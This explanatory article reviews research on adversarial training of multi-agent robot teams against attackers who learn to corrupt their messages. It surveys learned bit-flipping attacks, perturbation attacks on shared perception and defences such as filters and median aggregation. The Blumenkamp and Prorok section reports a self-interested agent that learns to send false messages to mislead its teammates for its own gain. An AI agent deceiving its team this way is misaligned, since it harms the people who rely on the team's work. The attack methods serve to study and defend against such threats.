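# Adversarial training of robot teams against attackers who learn to corrupt their messages

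## How do robot teams communicate, and how can an attacker learn to exploit it?

In adversarial training, a robot team practises its task while an attacker tampers with the messages its members send one another, so that the team learns to do well despite the tampering. The robots might be drones watching a wildfire, cars sharing sensor data, or small wheeled machines chasing a target across a laboratory table. Most of the research uses only simulated robots, and the field calls both simulated and physical robots "agents". The subject belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents improve at a task by trial and error. The concern about attacks comes from older work on image recognition, where researchers found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a trained neural network give a wrong answer.

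### Why the robots send messages

Robots on a team need messages largely because each one sees only part of the scene. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) illustrates this with a standard test game. Several predators search a square grid for a prey that stays put. They move one cell at a time and see only a short distance. A predator that reaches the prey stops there and collects a reward until the run ends, and the reward is larger when more predators arrive. A predator that has found the prey can tell its teammates where to go, so that they don't have to keep searching alone.

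Messages also help with a problem specific to learning in groups. All the agents change their behaviour at once, so each agent's environment keeps changing for reasons it cannot observe. Information from teammates makes those changes easier to follow.

Agents can learn their own communication code instead of using one written by designers. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) treats a message as a second kind of action. At every step, each agent chooses an action and a message. The other agents observe the message, which has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. In the simpler of the paper's two methods, a neural network estimates the return (the total reward collected in one run of the task) that will follow from each possible action and each possible message, and the agent usually picks the action and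 the message with the highest estimates. Communication is hard to start this way because a useful message leads to a reward only if the receiver already knows how to act on it. If the receiver does not, the sender learns to stop sending the message.

Their second method avoids this problem by connecting the agents during training. The sender's output goes directly into the receiver's network as an ordinary number, so the receiver's error can pass back through the connection and be used to correct the sender's messages. After training, the number is reduced to a single bit, 1 if it was positive and 0 otherwise. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022) note in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* that short binary messages suit radio links with little bandwidth. They also describe CommNet, another early design, in which each agent receives the average of the vectors that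 the others send. This average gives a sender controlled by an attacker the same weight as any other.

Most such teams learn through centralised training with decentralised execution. Training takes place in one program, typically a simulator, which can use information that no robot will have in the field. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) says this information can include the other agents' policies and a joint estimate of value. A common design gives each robot its own "actor", the network that chooses its actions, and trains all the actors with a shared "critic", a network that scores what the team does as a whole. After training, the critic is no longer used, and each robot acts on its own observations and whatever messages the task allows. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is still the dominant approach to cooperative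 teams.

Training in a simulator where no message is false can leave a robot team vulnerable to attack, because nothing penalises a robot for acting on everything it receives. The team may not encounter a false message until it is deployed.

### The decision model

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, extended with messages. The version below follows *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), with slightly simpler symbols.

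A team has $N$ agents. At each step the environment is in some state that no agent sees in full. Agent $i$ receives a private observation $o_i$ and adds it to its history $h_i$, which also records its past actions. It receives incoming messages $m_i^{in}$. It then makes two choices:

$$m_i^{out} \sim \nu_i(\cdot \mid h_i, m_i^{in}), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i, m_i^{in})$$

The message policy $\nu_i$ produces the outgoing message and the action policy $\pi_i$ produces the action. The actions together move the environment to its next state, and the whole team receives one shared reward $r_t$. Training aims to make the expected return as large as possible:

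$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The problem is cooperative because the robots share the same reward.

The speaker-listener task from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) is about the smallest example of a team that depends on communication. The speaker sees the colour of the correct landmark. The listener can move, but does not know which of three coloured landmarks is correct. It can find out only from the speaker's message, so an attacker who can turn the signal for one colour into the signal for another controls where the listener goes.

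Only tiny cases can be solved exactly. Amato notes that finding the best joint policy for a finite Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, so in practice the computation required grows roughly doubly exponentially. Trained teams and trained attackers therefore only approximate the best policies, which affects how much a test can prove.

### Who can corrupt a message

An interceptor alters messages between sender and receiver. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) distinguishes this from injecting new malicious messages, and its attacker also selects which messages to alter. The attacker is also an interceptor in the robot experiment from *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023), described later.

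Encryption does not stop a captured teammate from sending false messages. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, point out that an attacker who has hacked an agent can change its messages before they leave it, so the false message travels through the protected channel like any other. In the attack described by Xue and colleagues, teammates do not know which agent is malicious. The captured agent is even harder to spot because it keeps following its old action policy and alters only its messages, either by adding a disturbance to the honest message or by blending the two.

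Larger teams are somewhat harder to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied simulated drones and self-driving cars that share processed sensor data to detect objects. One malicious member could badly degrade a teammate's detections with a message that looked the same as an honest one, but the attack weakened as honest members joined, because pooling more messages dilutes the false one. Several attackers could restore the attack's strength by optimising their false messages jointly.

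A self-interested robot maximises its own reward and is not rewarded for harming the team as such. It receives the same kinds of observations and messages as any other member, and controls only its own behaviour and messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that self-interest alone can be enough for such a robot to learn to mislead the others.

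Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the team's trained networks and can calculate how each change to a message would alter a robot's decision. A black-box attacker can use only what it observes. The attack budget, which limits how many messages an attacker may change and by how much, also varies widely between studies.

| Study | Attacker's position | What the attacker knows | What the attacker may change |
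|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Captured teammate | The full network, or a stand-in built with the help of intercepted messages | Every number in its own message, each by no more than a small fixed amount |
| Xue and colleagues | Captured teammate | Its own history, the messages it receives and the message it was about to send | Its own message, with a penalty for straying far from the honest one |
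| Sun and colleagues | Interceptor or captured teammates | Anything, including the victim's policy | Anything at all, in fewer than half of the messages a robot receives |
| Standen and colleagues | Interceptor | The full network | A set number of the messages reaching one robot, within a size limit |
| Wu and colleagues | Interceptor | Every agent's observations, messages and actions | Any bit of any message, with a penalty for each flip |

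These budgets restrict attackers in different ways, so they can't be ranked on one scale from weak to strong. Tu and colleagues keep every change small because, they argue, subtle messages are the hardest to detect. Sun and colleagues object that realistic attacks can be numerically large and still look innocent, as when an attacker swaps one word in a sentence, so they limit how many messages the attacker can change rather than the size of each change. A team that withstands one kind of attacker may be helpless against the other. Wu and colleagues' interceptor falls outside both limits, since it can alter every message and need not leave an honest majority.

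### How an attacker learns, and what it means to train against one

The simplest attack is to send random noise, and teams often cope with it. Sun and colleagues give an example of how learning can make an attack more effective. Suppose a robot steers by the average of the GPS coordinates its teammates send. Random errors tend to cancel out, but an attacker who has learned how the robot steers can send one extreme coordinate that pulls the average towards a place the attacker chooses.

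Reinforcement learning can find such tricks without anyone specifying them. Xue and colleagues train a network to write the malicious messages and reward it with the negative of the team's reward, so it learns to send the messages that hurt the team most. Targeting the team's return matters because an attack can succeed without doing any harm. Standen and colleagues distinguish an attack's success, which is a change in the victim's action, from its impact, which is the damage to the team. A well-trained robot often has several good routes to its goal, and an attack may only push it from one to another.

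Adversarial training brings this attacker into the team's own training. Write $\theta$ for everything the team can adjust, $\phi$ for the attacker's policy, $B$ for the set of attacks within the budget, and $J(\theta, \phi)$ for the expected return when the two meet. The ideal is a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \min_{\phi \in B} \; J(\theta, \phi)$$

It reads from the inside out. For any given team, the inner part finds the attacker that does the most damage, called the best response to that team. The outer part then picks the team whose worst case is least bad. Xue and colleagues state the problem for a team whose adjustable part is a message filter, which detects suspect messages and repairs them before anyone uses them. The same form also covers a team that changes how it reads messages, whom it listens to or how it acts.

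Solving the inner problem afresh at every step of the team's training would be very expensive. A cheaper course is to train one attacker, call it $\phi_0$, stop its learning, and then train or test the team against it. This is a fixed attacker. An adaptive attacker trains, or trains again, against the finished defence. The difference is easy to state for a finished team $\hat\theta$ and any fixed attacker within the budget:

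$$J(\hat\theta, \phi_0) \;\ge\; \min_{\phi \in B} J(\hat\theta, \phi)$$

The return against a fixed attacker is at least the worst-case return, and may be far higher. A good score against $\phi_0$ therefore shows only that the team can handle $\phi_0$, not how it would fare against an attacker that knew about the defence. Xue and colleagues say they went beyond a message filter because its protection can fall off quickly once attackers know about it and adapt.

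A test with an adaptive attacker comes closer to the right-hand side, but it can still overstate how well the defence works. The attacker's training may stall before it reaches the best response, and the true worst case is then lower than the measured one. Only a certified defence gives a lower bound on the worst case, because it comes with a mathematically proven limit on the damage that any attack within the budget can do.

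Authors use the word "adaptive" loosely. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) uses "learned adaptive attack" for an attack that uses reinforcement learning to lower the victim's reward, as opposed to one that sends random messages. An attack can have this label whether it trained against the finished defence or against an earlier, undefended team, so readers have to check which it was for each experiment.

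### An attack learned by watching

Xue and colleagues' attacker learns by interfering with the team and observing its actual rewards. The team's operators might well notice the interference. Wu and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker could do if it didn't interfere with the team until it was ready to attack. They assume the attacker has broken into the network and can record what every robot observes, sends and does, but has no access to the robots' policies or rewards.

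The attacker first trains a copy of each robot, a surrogate policy that predicts the robot's action from its observation and the messages it receives. It then needs some measure of harm, and without rewards it has to guess at one. Wu and colleagues reason that a trained team mostly does sensible things, so behaviour that the surrogates rate as unlikely is probably bad for the team. The attacker's reward for a step is the average, over the $N$ robots, of how surprising their actions are:

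$$R_{adv} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \log \pi^{surr}_j(a_j \mid o_j, m_j)$$

A critic learns from the recordings which situations and actions lead to high values of this quantity over time. A message-altering policy then learns which bits to flip. It proposes some flips, the surrogates predict how the robots would respond, and the critic scores the result. A penalty for each flipped bit discourages the policy from flipping too many. All of this runs offline. The guess about rewards is the least reliable step, since unusual behaviour need not be bad, but it worked well enough in these tasks.

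All three tasks were adapted from the 2017 collection that includes the speaker-listener task, and all use 16-bit messages. In predator-capture-prey, the robots that must catch the prey are blind and depend entirely on messages from three teammates who can see, so the attacker intercepts 48 bits on the way to each blind robot. In partially observable predator-prey, every predator can see the prey once it comes close and uses messages to call the others. In speaker-listener, one 16-bit message tells the listener which colour to head for.

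Wu and colleagues compared the learned attacker with random flipping of the same number of bits, to separate the effect of learning from that of interference alone. In all three tasks and at every number of flips tested, the learned attacker reduced the team's reward and its number of contacts with the target more than random flipping did. The gap narrowed when the attacker could flip only a few bits. The table gives the reward lost per flipped bit (counting fewer than three flips as three) and includes a version of the attacker that had access to the robots' true policies and rewards.

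| Task | Share of bits flipped by the learned attacker | Loss per bit, learned attacker | Loss per bit, random flipping | Loss per bit, attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | 7.5% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Partially observable predator-prey | 28.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Speaker-listener | about 8% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Working from recordings therefore barely weakened the attacker in the two pursuit tasks. Random flipping had almost no effect in partially observable predator-prey, however many bits it changed. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the predators' ability to see for themselves, which makes them less dependent on messages. The learned attacker still succeeded, causing predators to ignore prey in plain view. But it had to flip a much larger share of the bits, which suggests that a robot's own sensors make attacks harder.

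Wu and colleagues then ran the attack on physical robots in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory where miniature wheeled robots drive about under an overhead camera. They ran three episodes per task, again with equal numbers of flipped bits. In predator-capture-prey the average reward was -0.71 under the learned attack and -0.18 under random flipping. In speaker-listener the figures were -0.43 and -0.21, and the listener never reached its target under the learned attack. (The laboratory forbids real collisions, so contacts had to be worked out afterwards from the recorded tracks.)

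The figures for the third task, partially observable predator-prey, are best left aside. The averages printed for it under attack are identical to those for predator-capture-prey, and they disagree with the values for the individual robots, which average about -0.78. The headline claim that the attack reduces reward by 201% compared with random flipping also means little, because the baseline reward is so close to zero. The other two tasks show a clear difference in the expected direction, but from very few runs. Wu and colleagues report no physical runs without an attack, so we don't know how much the attack reduces the team's performance on real robots compared with no attack.

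Ordinary training does not seem to remove a weakness that an attacker has learned to exploit. Wu and colleagues froze the attacker and trained the simulated team for another 10,000 episodes, testing the old attack every 1,000. The attack lost only a little of its effect and became somewhat more variable. The team's policies had changed, but nothing in the extra training pushed them away from the weakness.

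They tested no defence, but they suggested two. The first was a parity bit, an extra bit that records whether the number of ones in a message is odd or even. Two flips would cancel out and go undetected, and an attacker on the channel could also flip the parity bit itself. The second, more ambitious suggestion was that a team with past experience of its attackers could "learn a response strategy by adjusting its communication scheme". They left open whether a team can do this, and whether what it learns would still work once the attacker trains again.

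## Does a team that retrains against a known attacker recover?

The team trained by Wu and colleagues stayed vulnerable because it kept training without the attacker. In 2020, Blumenkamp and Prorok had instead let a team continue training while one member sent it misleading messages, and the team recovered most of the performance it had lost. But that member had stopped learning by then, so the team was adapting to a fixed opponent.

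### Three phases of training

Blumenkamp and Prorok set three tasks on square grids. In coverage, six robots try to visit every free cell of a 24-by-24 grid, two-fifths of which is filled with random obstacles. A robot earns one point for entering a cell that no robot has visited. Split coverage keeps this rule, but a wall with a single gap divides the grid, the robots start on the left, and only cells on the right earn points. In path planning, 16 robots move through a 12-by-12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Each robot has its own goal and earns a point for every step it spends there during a 50-step run. Two robots can't occupy the same cell and no robot sees where the others are, so they need messages to keep out of one another's way.

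The communication channel is itself part of a neural network. Each robot turns its observation into a vector, which is its message. A graph neural network, whose connections follow the radio links between robots, then combines the messages:

$$X' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S^k X H_k$$

Row $i$ of $X$ is robot $i$'s message. The matrix $S$ records which robots are in range of each other, so $S^k X$ gathers the messages that reach each robot over $k$ links. The team learns the weights $H_k$. Row $i$ of $X'$ combines robot $i$'s own observation with the messages it has received, and the robot chooses its action from that row. A robot therefore receives its neighbours' messages already added together, with no label showing who sent which.

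In the first phase, all the robots cooperate. Each has its own reward, but the training rule also favours actions and messages that raise the others' rewards, so the team learns to maximise the sum of all the rewards.

In the second phase, Blumenkamp and Prorok replaced one robot with a self-interested agent and held the rest of the team fixed. The agent has its own adjustable weights $\phi$, which it changes in the direction

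$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[A \sum_{j} \nabla_{\phi} \log \pi_j(a_j \mid o)\Big]$$

Here $A$ measures how much better than expected the agent did for itself, and $\pi_j(a_j \mid o)$ is the probability that robot $j$ takes action $a_j$ given everyone's observations $o$. The sum runs over every robot because the agent's messages influence what the others do. If a message sends a teammate the wrong way and leaves more unvisited cells for the agent, training makes that message more likely.

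In the third phase, the self-interested agent stopped learning and the team resumed training with the agent still present. The table shows the team's average return per robot over 100 test episodes. It includes a variant of the second phase in which the agent could not send messages. The last column shows the gain from re-adaptation divided by the original loss.

| Task | Original team | Team facing the lying agent | Team facing a silent agent | Team after re-adaptation | Share of loss recovered |
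|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 71% |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 88% |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 90% |

The self-interested agent lost its advantage. Its return fell from 103.7 to 32.9 in coverage, from 90.9 to 10.4 in split coverage and from 37.7 to 5.6 in path planning. The spread that Blumenkamp and Prorok report beside each average covers only variation between test episodes, so it is unknown how much the results would change if they repeated the training from scratch.

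### How they showed that the messages were false

The messages are vectors of numbers, so it isn't obvious whether they are true or false. To read them, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter, a separate network that reconstructs a cooperative robot's observation from its message. They then gave it the self-interested agent's messages. They scored the reconstructions by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. Reconstructions from cooperative messages scored 0.82 in coverage, 0.66 in split coverage and 1.00 in path planning, while those from the self-interested agent's messages scored 0.29, 0.11 and 0.32 respectively.

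A low score alone doesn't prove that the agent lied. The interpreter learned only the cooperative robots' code, so an agent that honestly used a different code would also score badly. Blumenkamp and Prorok found stronger evidence by training a second interpreter on the combined messages to recover each robot's picture of which cells the team had already covered. The example reconstructions scored 0.84 in coverage and 0.93 in split coverage with the agent's messages switched off, but only 0.38 and 0.42 with them switched on. The messages had therefore corrupted the other robots' picture of the grid, and the agent benefited.

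The agent lied only when it had something to gain. In another test, Blumenkamp and Prorok put the self-interested agent alone in one half of a divided grid and the team in the other, and left the radio links intact. The agent learned to cover its own half. The team's return stayed level while the agent trained, and switching the agent's messages on or off made no difference. A robot with selfish goals may therefore be harmless until it competes with the others for space, a charger or a target. An attacker that is rewarded for lowering the team's return, as in the work of Xue and colleagues, always has an incentive to lie.

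### What counts as full recovery

The original team is an imperfect baseline because it had no competitor. In the coverage tasks, the team can't have any cell that a competitor takes, so even a team that detected every false message would collect less than before.

The published first-phase averages appear to divide the whole team's points among five robots instead of six. In split coverage, six robots averaging 52.9 points would need 317 cells at one point each, but the right half of the grid has at most 288. Five robots would need about 264, which matches the 264 to 265 points that five team members and the self-interested agent collected together in the later phases. In coverage, six robots averaging 67.1 would collect 403 points on a grid with about 346 free cells, while five would collect 336. If this reading is right, an honest team of six would have averaged about 56 in coverage and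 44 in split coverage, less than the re-adapted teams' 60.8 and 50.8.

The same sums show that the lies badly damaged the job itself only in path planning. In split coverage, the robots visited practically the same number of cells by the end of the run whether or not the agent lied. In coverage, the total fell by only about 2% compared with a silent agent. The lies in these two tasks mostly decided who collected the points, and someone who only wanted the area searched might not have noticed, though the totals don't measure how quickly the robots finished. Path planning is the most informative of the three results for anyone worried about sabotage, because the 16 robots together collected about 438 points with a silent agent and only 171 with a lying one. Re-adaptation brought the total back to about 412.

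The team facing a silent agent is a fairer baseline than the original team, because a competitor is present but sends no false messages. Against this baseline, the re-adapted team recovered 95% of its loss in path planning and more than 100% in both coverage tasks. But the comparison favours the re-adapted team, because it had practised against its competitor and the team facing the silent agent had not. A cleaner test would give both teams the same amount of extra practice.

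### What the team may have learned

The simplest explanation is that the team learned to ignore the attacker's false messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok tested the re-adapted team with those messages on and off, and it performed no worse with them on.

The re-adapted team seems to have kept using honest messages rather than ignoring all communication. In split coverage, it averaged 50.8, compared with 38.9 for a team that never had any communication. In path planning, the figures were 27.1 and 22.4. Part of these gaps could come from the re-adapted team's extra training. In coverage, the comparison doesn't help, because the team without communication had no competitor and scored 63.2, slightly more than the re-adapted team.

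Ignoring one sender is hard in this network because messages arrive added together, but the team could do it by changing how it encodes its messages. If honest robots moved their information into parts of the vector that the liar's old messages barely affected, the learned weights $H_k$ could keep those parts and discard the rest. This defence would protect the team only until the liar learned the new encoding.

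Alternatively, the team may have learned to decode the lies. The agent's policy was fixed, so a false message may have been a reliable clue to where the agent was or what it was about to do. If the team relied on such clues, it should have done worse with the messages off. Blumenkamp and Prorok report only that the messages didn't hurt the team's performance, so they may have helped slightly.

The agent's own results suggest that the team did more than ignore its messages. If the team had only ignored them, the agent should have done about as well as a silent one, but it did worse in all three tasks: 32.9 against 45.5 in coverage, 10.4 against 27.6 in split coverage and 5.6 against 17.8 in path planning. The robots may have learned to reach contested cells first, since a fixed opponent is predictable. Or the agent may have done worse because it had learned to read the team's old messages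 and could no longer follow the new ones. The team may even have learned to mislead the agent, since the training rule that let the agent learn to steer the team could also let the team learn to steer the agent.

A team that had learned general caution about implausible messages should cope with a new attacker, but one that had memorised a single opponent's habits or moved to a private code might not. Running the original interpreter on the re-adapted team's messages would show whether the code had changed, and putting a different self-interested agent into the team would show whether the protection carried over. Blumenkamp and Prorok reported neither test. They wrote that adaptation "neutralized" adversarial communication, which is fair for the agent they trained. They left the case in which both sides keep learning to future work.

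### Retraining shared perception

Tu and colleagues tried adversarial training on a simpler problem, shared object detection. The agents don't choose actions based on what they detect, so there is no return to measure and an early mistake can't disrupt later decisions.

Tu and colleagues built two tasks. In the first, which imitates a fleet of drones, two to seven cameras view a table holding four to eight objects, and each camera's network shares its processed image. In the second, up to seven self-driving cars share processed data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The driving scenes start from real recordings, but a simulator generates what the other cars would have seen. They scored both tasks by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones, up to a perfect score of 100. A detected box counted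 as correct if it closely matched the true one.

The white-box attacker searches for a disturbance $\delta$ to add to its message instead of training a policy. It calculates how to change each number in the message to cause more errors, with no number moving by more than 0.1. The disturbance lowers the victim's confidence in real objects and raises it for objects that aren't there. In the drone task, the attacker refines the disturbance 15 times per scene. In the driving task, it takes one step per frame, starting from the previous frame's disturbance and shifting it to allow for the car's movement. Random noise of the same size had no effect on detection.

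With two cars, one of them malicious, the attack cut average precision from 82.2 to 7.6. With four cars, average precision fell from 89.9 to 52.3, and with six, from 92.9 to 76.2. Even without an attack, the extra honest cars raised the score because they added views of the scene. Adding honest teammates helped much less in the drone task, where a single attacker among six still cut the score to 13.8.

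How the network combines messages greatly affected the score under attack, even without adversarial training. When Tu and colleagues replaced the driving system's graph network with a plain average, the score under attack with six cars fell from 76.2 to 41.8. When they kept the graph network but used the median of the incoming messages, the score rose to 86.3. One extreme value can't easily move a median, but taking the median also discards information, so the score without an attack dropped from 92.9 to 90.8.

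For adversarial training, Tu and colleagues used the detection version of the max-min problem described earlier:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(m_1, \dots, m_i + \delta, \dots, m_N; \theta)\Big]$$

$L$ is the detection error, $m_i$ is the attacker's message and $\epsilon$ is the limit on each change. For every training example, the attacker searches for a new disturbance against the current network, and the network learns to detect the objects despite it. Unlike the opponent in Blumenkamp and Prorok's third phase, which never changed, this attack adapts to the defence throughout training. At test time, the attacker again uses the weights of the network it is attacking.

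The table gives average precision with four cars in the scene. Where there were several attackers, they optimised their messages together.

| Attackers during training | Tested with none | Tested with 1 | Tested with 2 | Tested with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.5 |

Training against one attacker removed nearly all the damage a single attacker could do. It protected the system only partly against three attackers, where it scored 75.3, compared with 88.5 for a system trained against three. Training against more attackers than the system later faced did not hurt its performance under attack. With no attacker present, adversarial training lowered the score by less than half a point, and training against one attacker raised it slightly. This loss is smaller than results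 in image recognition would suggest, since adversarial training there often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Redundancy probably explains some of it. A car that receives a bad message still has its own lidar and, usually, honest messages about the same objects, while a blind robot in predator-capture-prey has no such fallback. Tu and colleagues found it easier to recover from attacks in their multi-agent setting than in the usual single-agent one.

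The results might have been worse against a determined attacker, for two reasons. The driving attack took only one step per frame, and a longer search might have found a more damaging attack. The test also used the same search method and size limit as the training. Tu and colleagues say that adversarial training requires knowledge of the threat, meaning what the attacker can change and by how much.

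### Attacks missing from the training

Changing the search method can be enough to defeat the training. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) simulated cars at an intersection, where one car had five teammates, one of them malicious. It trained a detector against projected gradient descent, the repeated search that Tu and colleagues used, and tested it with the Carlini and Wagner attack, another gradient-based method from image recognition. The scores below are again average precision, with a looser rule for matching boxes.

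| Condition | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Car with five honest teammates | 81.8 |
| Car using only its own sensors | 64.1 |
| Untrained defence, projected gradient descent | 44.2 |
| Adversarially trained detector, projected gradient descent | 75.6 |
| Adversarially trained detector, Carlini and Wagner attack | 43.2 |

The trained detector recovered most of the benefit of teamwork against the familiar attack. But it did far worse against the unfamiliar attack than a car that ignored all messages, a defence that needs no training.

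The experiment is small, covering one car's view of one 100-frame scene. Li and colleagues also ran the unfamiliar attack, Carlini and Wagner, for 30 rounds and projected gradient descent for 15, so the attacks differed in search length as well as method. They give no score for an undefended detector under the Carlini and Wagner attack, so we can't tell whether the training gave any protection against it. They were also comparing adversarial training with their own method, in which a car samples groups of teammates and uses a group only if its messages leave the car's own detections largely unchanged. That method scored 77.9 and 74.5 under the two attacks.

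*SABER* (2025) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because it concerns a single car that detects objects with cameras and exchanges no messages. It replaced a tenth of the detector's training data with images altered by projected gradient descent, trained the detector for two more passes through the data, and then placed an adversarial three-dimensional object in the scene. The retrained detector's scores still dropped substantially, even though the object had been optimised against the original detector. The retraining was light, so this shows only that a light version of the defence does not carry over to a very different attack.

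Recent research on cooperative driving has focused more on detecting malicious cars than on retraining the cars that receive their messages. *CP-Guard+* (2025) uses a classifier to pick out malicious cars. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) dismiss adversarial training in a sentence, citing limited generalisation and heavy computation, and don't test it. Their alternative relies on a scene changing little from one frame to the next. Each frame, the car splits the incoming messages into two groups, checks which group's detections agree with the last trusted frame, and gradually works out which vehicles keep appearing in the group that disagrees. This restored between 79.4% and 86.9% of the precision the system had before the attack. On these figures, detection does not clearly beat Tu and colleagues' near-complete recovery, but it doesn't require anyone to guess the attack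 in advance. Outside driving, *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025) describes a robot team that treats the effects of an attack as missing or spurious measurements when it estimates its teammates' positions, which also avoids retraining the perception network.

Meanwhile, the attacks have improved. In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to write the false messages. Training takes 6 to 16 minutes offline against a frozen copy of a perception system. The network then produces each disturbance in about 2 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds a car has to use the message. The attack was tested on HEAL, a system that lets vehicles with different sensors share features. It reduced HEAL's average precision, measured from 0 to 1, from 0.866 to 0.200 in simulation and from 0.744 to 0.290 on data recorded by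 two real vehicles and two roadside units. The limit on the size of the disturbances was generous, since random noise within the same limit lowered the simulated score from 0.866 to 0.744.

Adversarial training can only prepare a team for attacks that its inner search finds, and Wang and colleagues' comparison with older attacks shows that this search can be weak. On HEAL, the version of projected gradient descent common in earlier work on cooperative driving left the score at 0.822. It did less harm than random noise, so training against it would be weak preparation for a team on a system like HEAL. A carefully tuned search with 500 gradient calculations per frame lowered the score to 0.277, but still did less harm than the learned attacker. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to HEAL's design, in which more than 99% of the numbers in a message give the search no direction to follow.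 On a system of identical cars, where every part of the message gives the search some direction, the tuned search slightly outperformed the learned attacker. Tu and colleagues also used identical cars, so this weakness may not undermine their result.

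## What happens when the attacker learns again?

A team that retrains against a fixed attacker may learn only that attacker's habits. This can happen even with two robots and a single bit.

### A scout, a listener and an attacker

A scout sees which of two sites is correct and sends the listener one bit naming that site. The listener goes to one site and earns 1 point if it chose correctly and 0 otherwise. Each site is correct half the time. An attacker on the channel may flip the bit.

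Without an attacker, the listener learns to follow the bit and always earns the point. An attacker that trains against this listener learns to flip every bit, and the average return falls from 1 to 0. If the attacker then stops learning but keeps flipping every bit, the listener can retrain to invert the bit, and its return against this attacker goes back to 1. But if the attacker stops flipping, the listener still inverts the bit and goes to the wrong site every time.

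If the two sides keep taking turns to train, they cycle through the same strategies. The listener follows the messages, the attacker flips them, the listener inverts them, the attacker stops flipping, and the listener goes back to following. Every round of training succeeds against the latest opponent, but neither side is stronger after ten rounds than after two.

The cycle depends on each side being predictable. An attacker that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flip the bit makes it useless, because following it and inverting it both succeed half the time. Game theorists call a random choice among policies a mixed strategy. A listener that uses a fair coin to choose between following and inverting earns 0.5 on average whatever the attacker does. That is no better than guessing, but an attacker can reduce the reward to 0 if the listener always follows or always inverts.

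Suppose the listener also has a sensor that picks the right site 70% of the time. It can guarantee itself a score of 0.7 by ignoring the scout and following the sensor. While flipping is unlimited, no policy can guarantee more, because an attacker that tosses a coin to decide whether to flip leaves the sensor as the only source of information. The attacker does much better by randomizing this way than by always flipping or never flipping, since a listener that has adapted to either of those fixed strategies scores 1.

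An attack budget changes the answer. If the attacker can flip at most one message in five, a listener that follows every message is right at least 80% of the time, which beats the sensor. Following is then the best response to every attacker within the budget, so the cycle disappears. More generally, if the attacker can flip at most a share $b$ of the messages, the best guarantee is

$$\max(0.7,\; 1 - b)$$

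The listener should follow the scout when the attacker's budget $b$ is below 0.3 and trust its own sensor when $b$ is higher. Misjudging the budget is dangerous because a listener designed for one flip in five scores 0 against an attacker that can flip everything, when it could have scored 0.7 by trusting its sensor.

Teams face a similar choice when communication may simply fail. According to *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (2026), a common method for dividing resources guarantees at least half of the best possible result if the agents can see one another's choices, but it is not robust when they can't. The paper explores using randomisation to make one method work in both conditions, and presents its results as an initial step.

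### A filter trained on one attacker

Xue and colleagues encountered the listener's problem with learned messages and larger teams. They criticised Blumenkamp and Prorok for only retraining the team, and trained a separate message filter instead.

They tested it with three existing communication systems. CommNet, which averages the messages, controlled three predators chasing six randomly moving prey on a 7-by-7 grid. A catch earns 10 points and needs at least two predators to strike at once. One version has no penalty for a failed attempt, and the other deducts half a point. TarMAC, in which each receiver gives more weight to the messages most relevant to it, controlled cars crossing road junctions. NDQ, which trains agents to keep their messages short, controlled units in the combat game StarCraft II. One StarCraft task closely resembles the bit game because only a flying Overseer can find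 the enemy, and it has to tell its two teammates where to go.

In each team, they picked one agent at random to be malicious. A neural network sets the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, from which the attacker draws the false content. In slightly simplified form, the attacker's training objective is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|m^{out} - m^{adv}\|^2\big]$$

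The first term is the negative of the team's return. The second penalises the attacker for moving the message it sends, $m^{adv}$, away from the honest message, $m^{out}$. The penalty's weight, $\alpha$, is only 0.001, and there is no hard limit on how far the message can move. In the one case Xue and colleagues examined closely, the altered messages looked quite different from the honest ones. The attacker is therefore closer to one that can flip every bit than to one that can flip one in five, though it controls only one sender. In the three-agent teams, that sender is one of the two teammates an honest robot can hear from.

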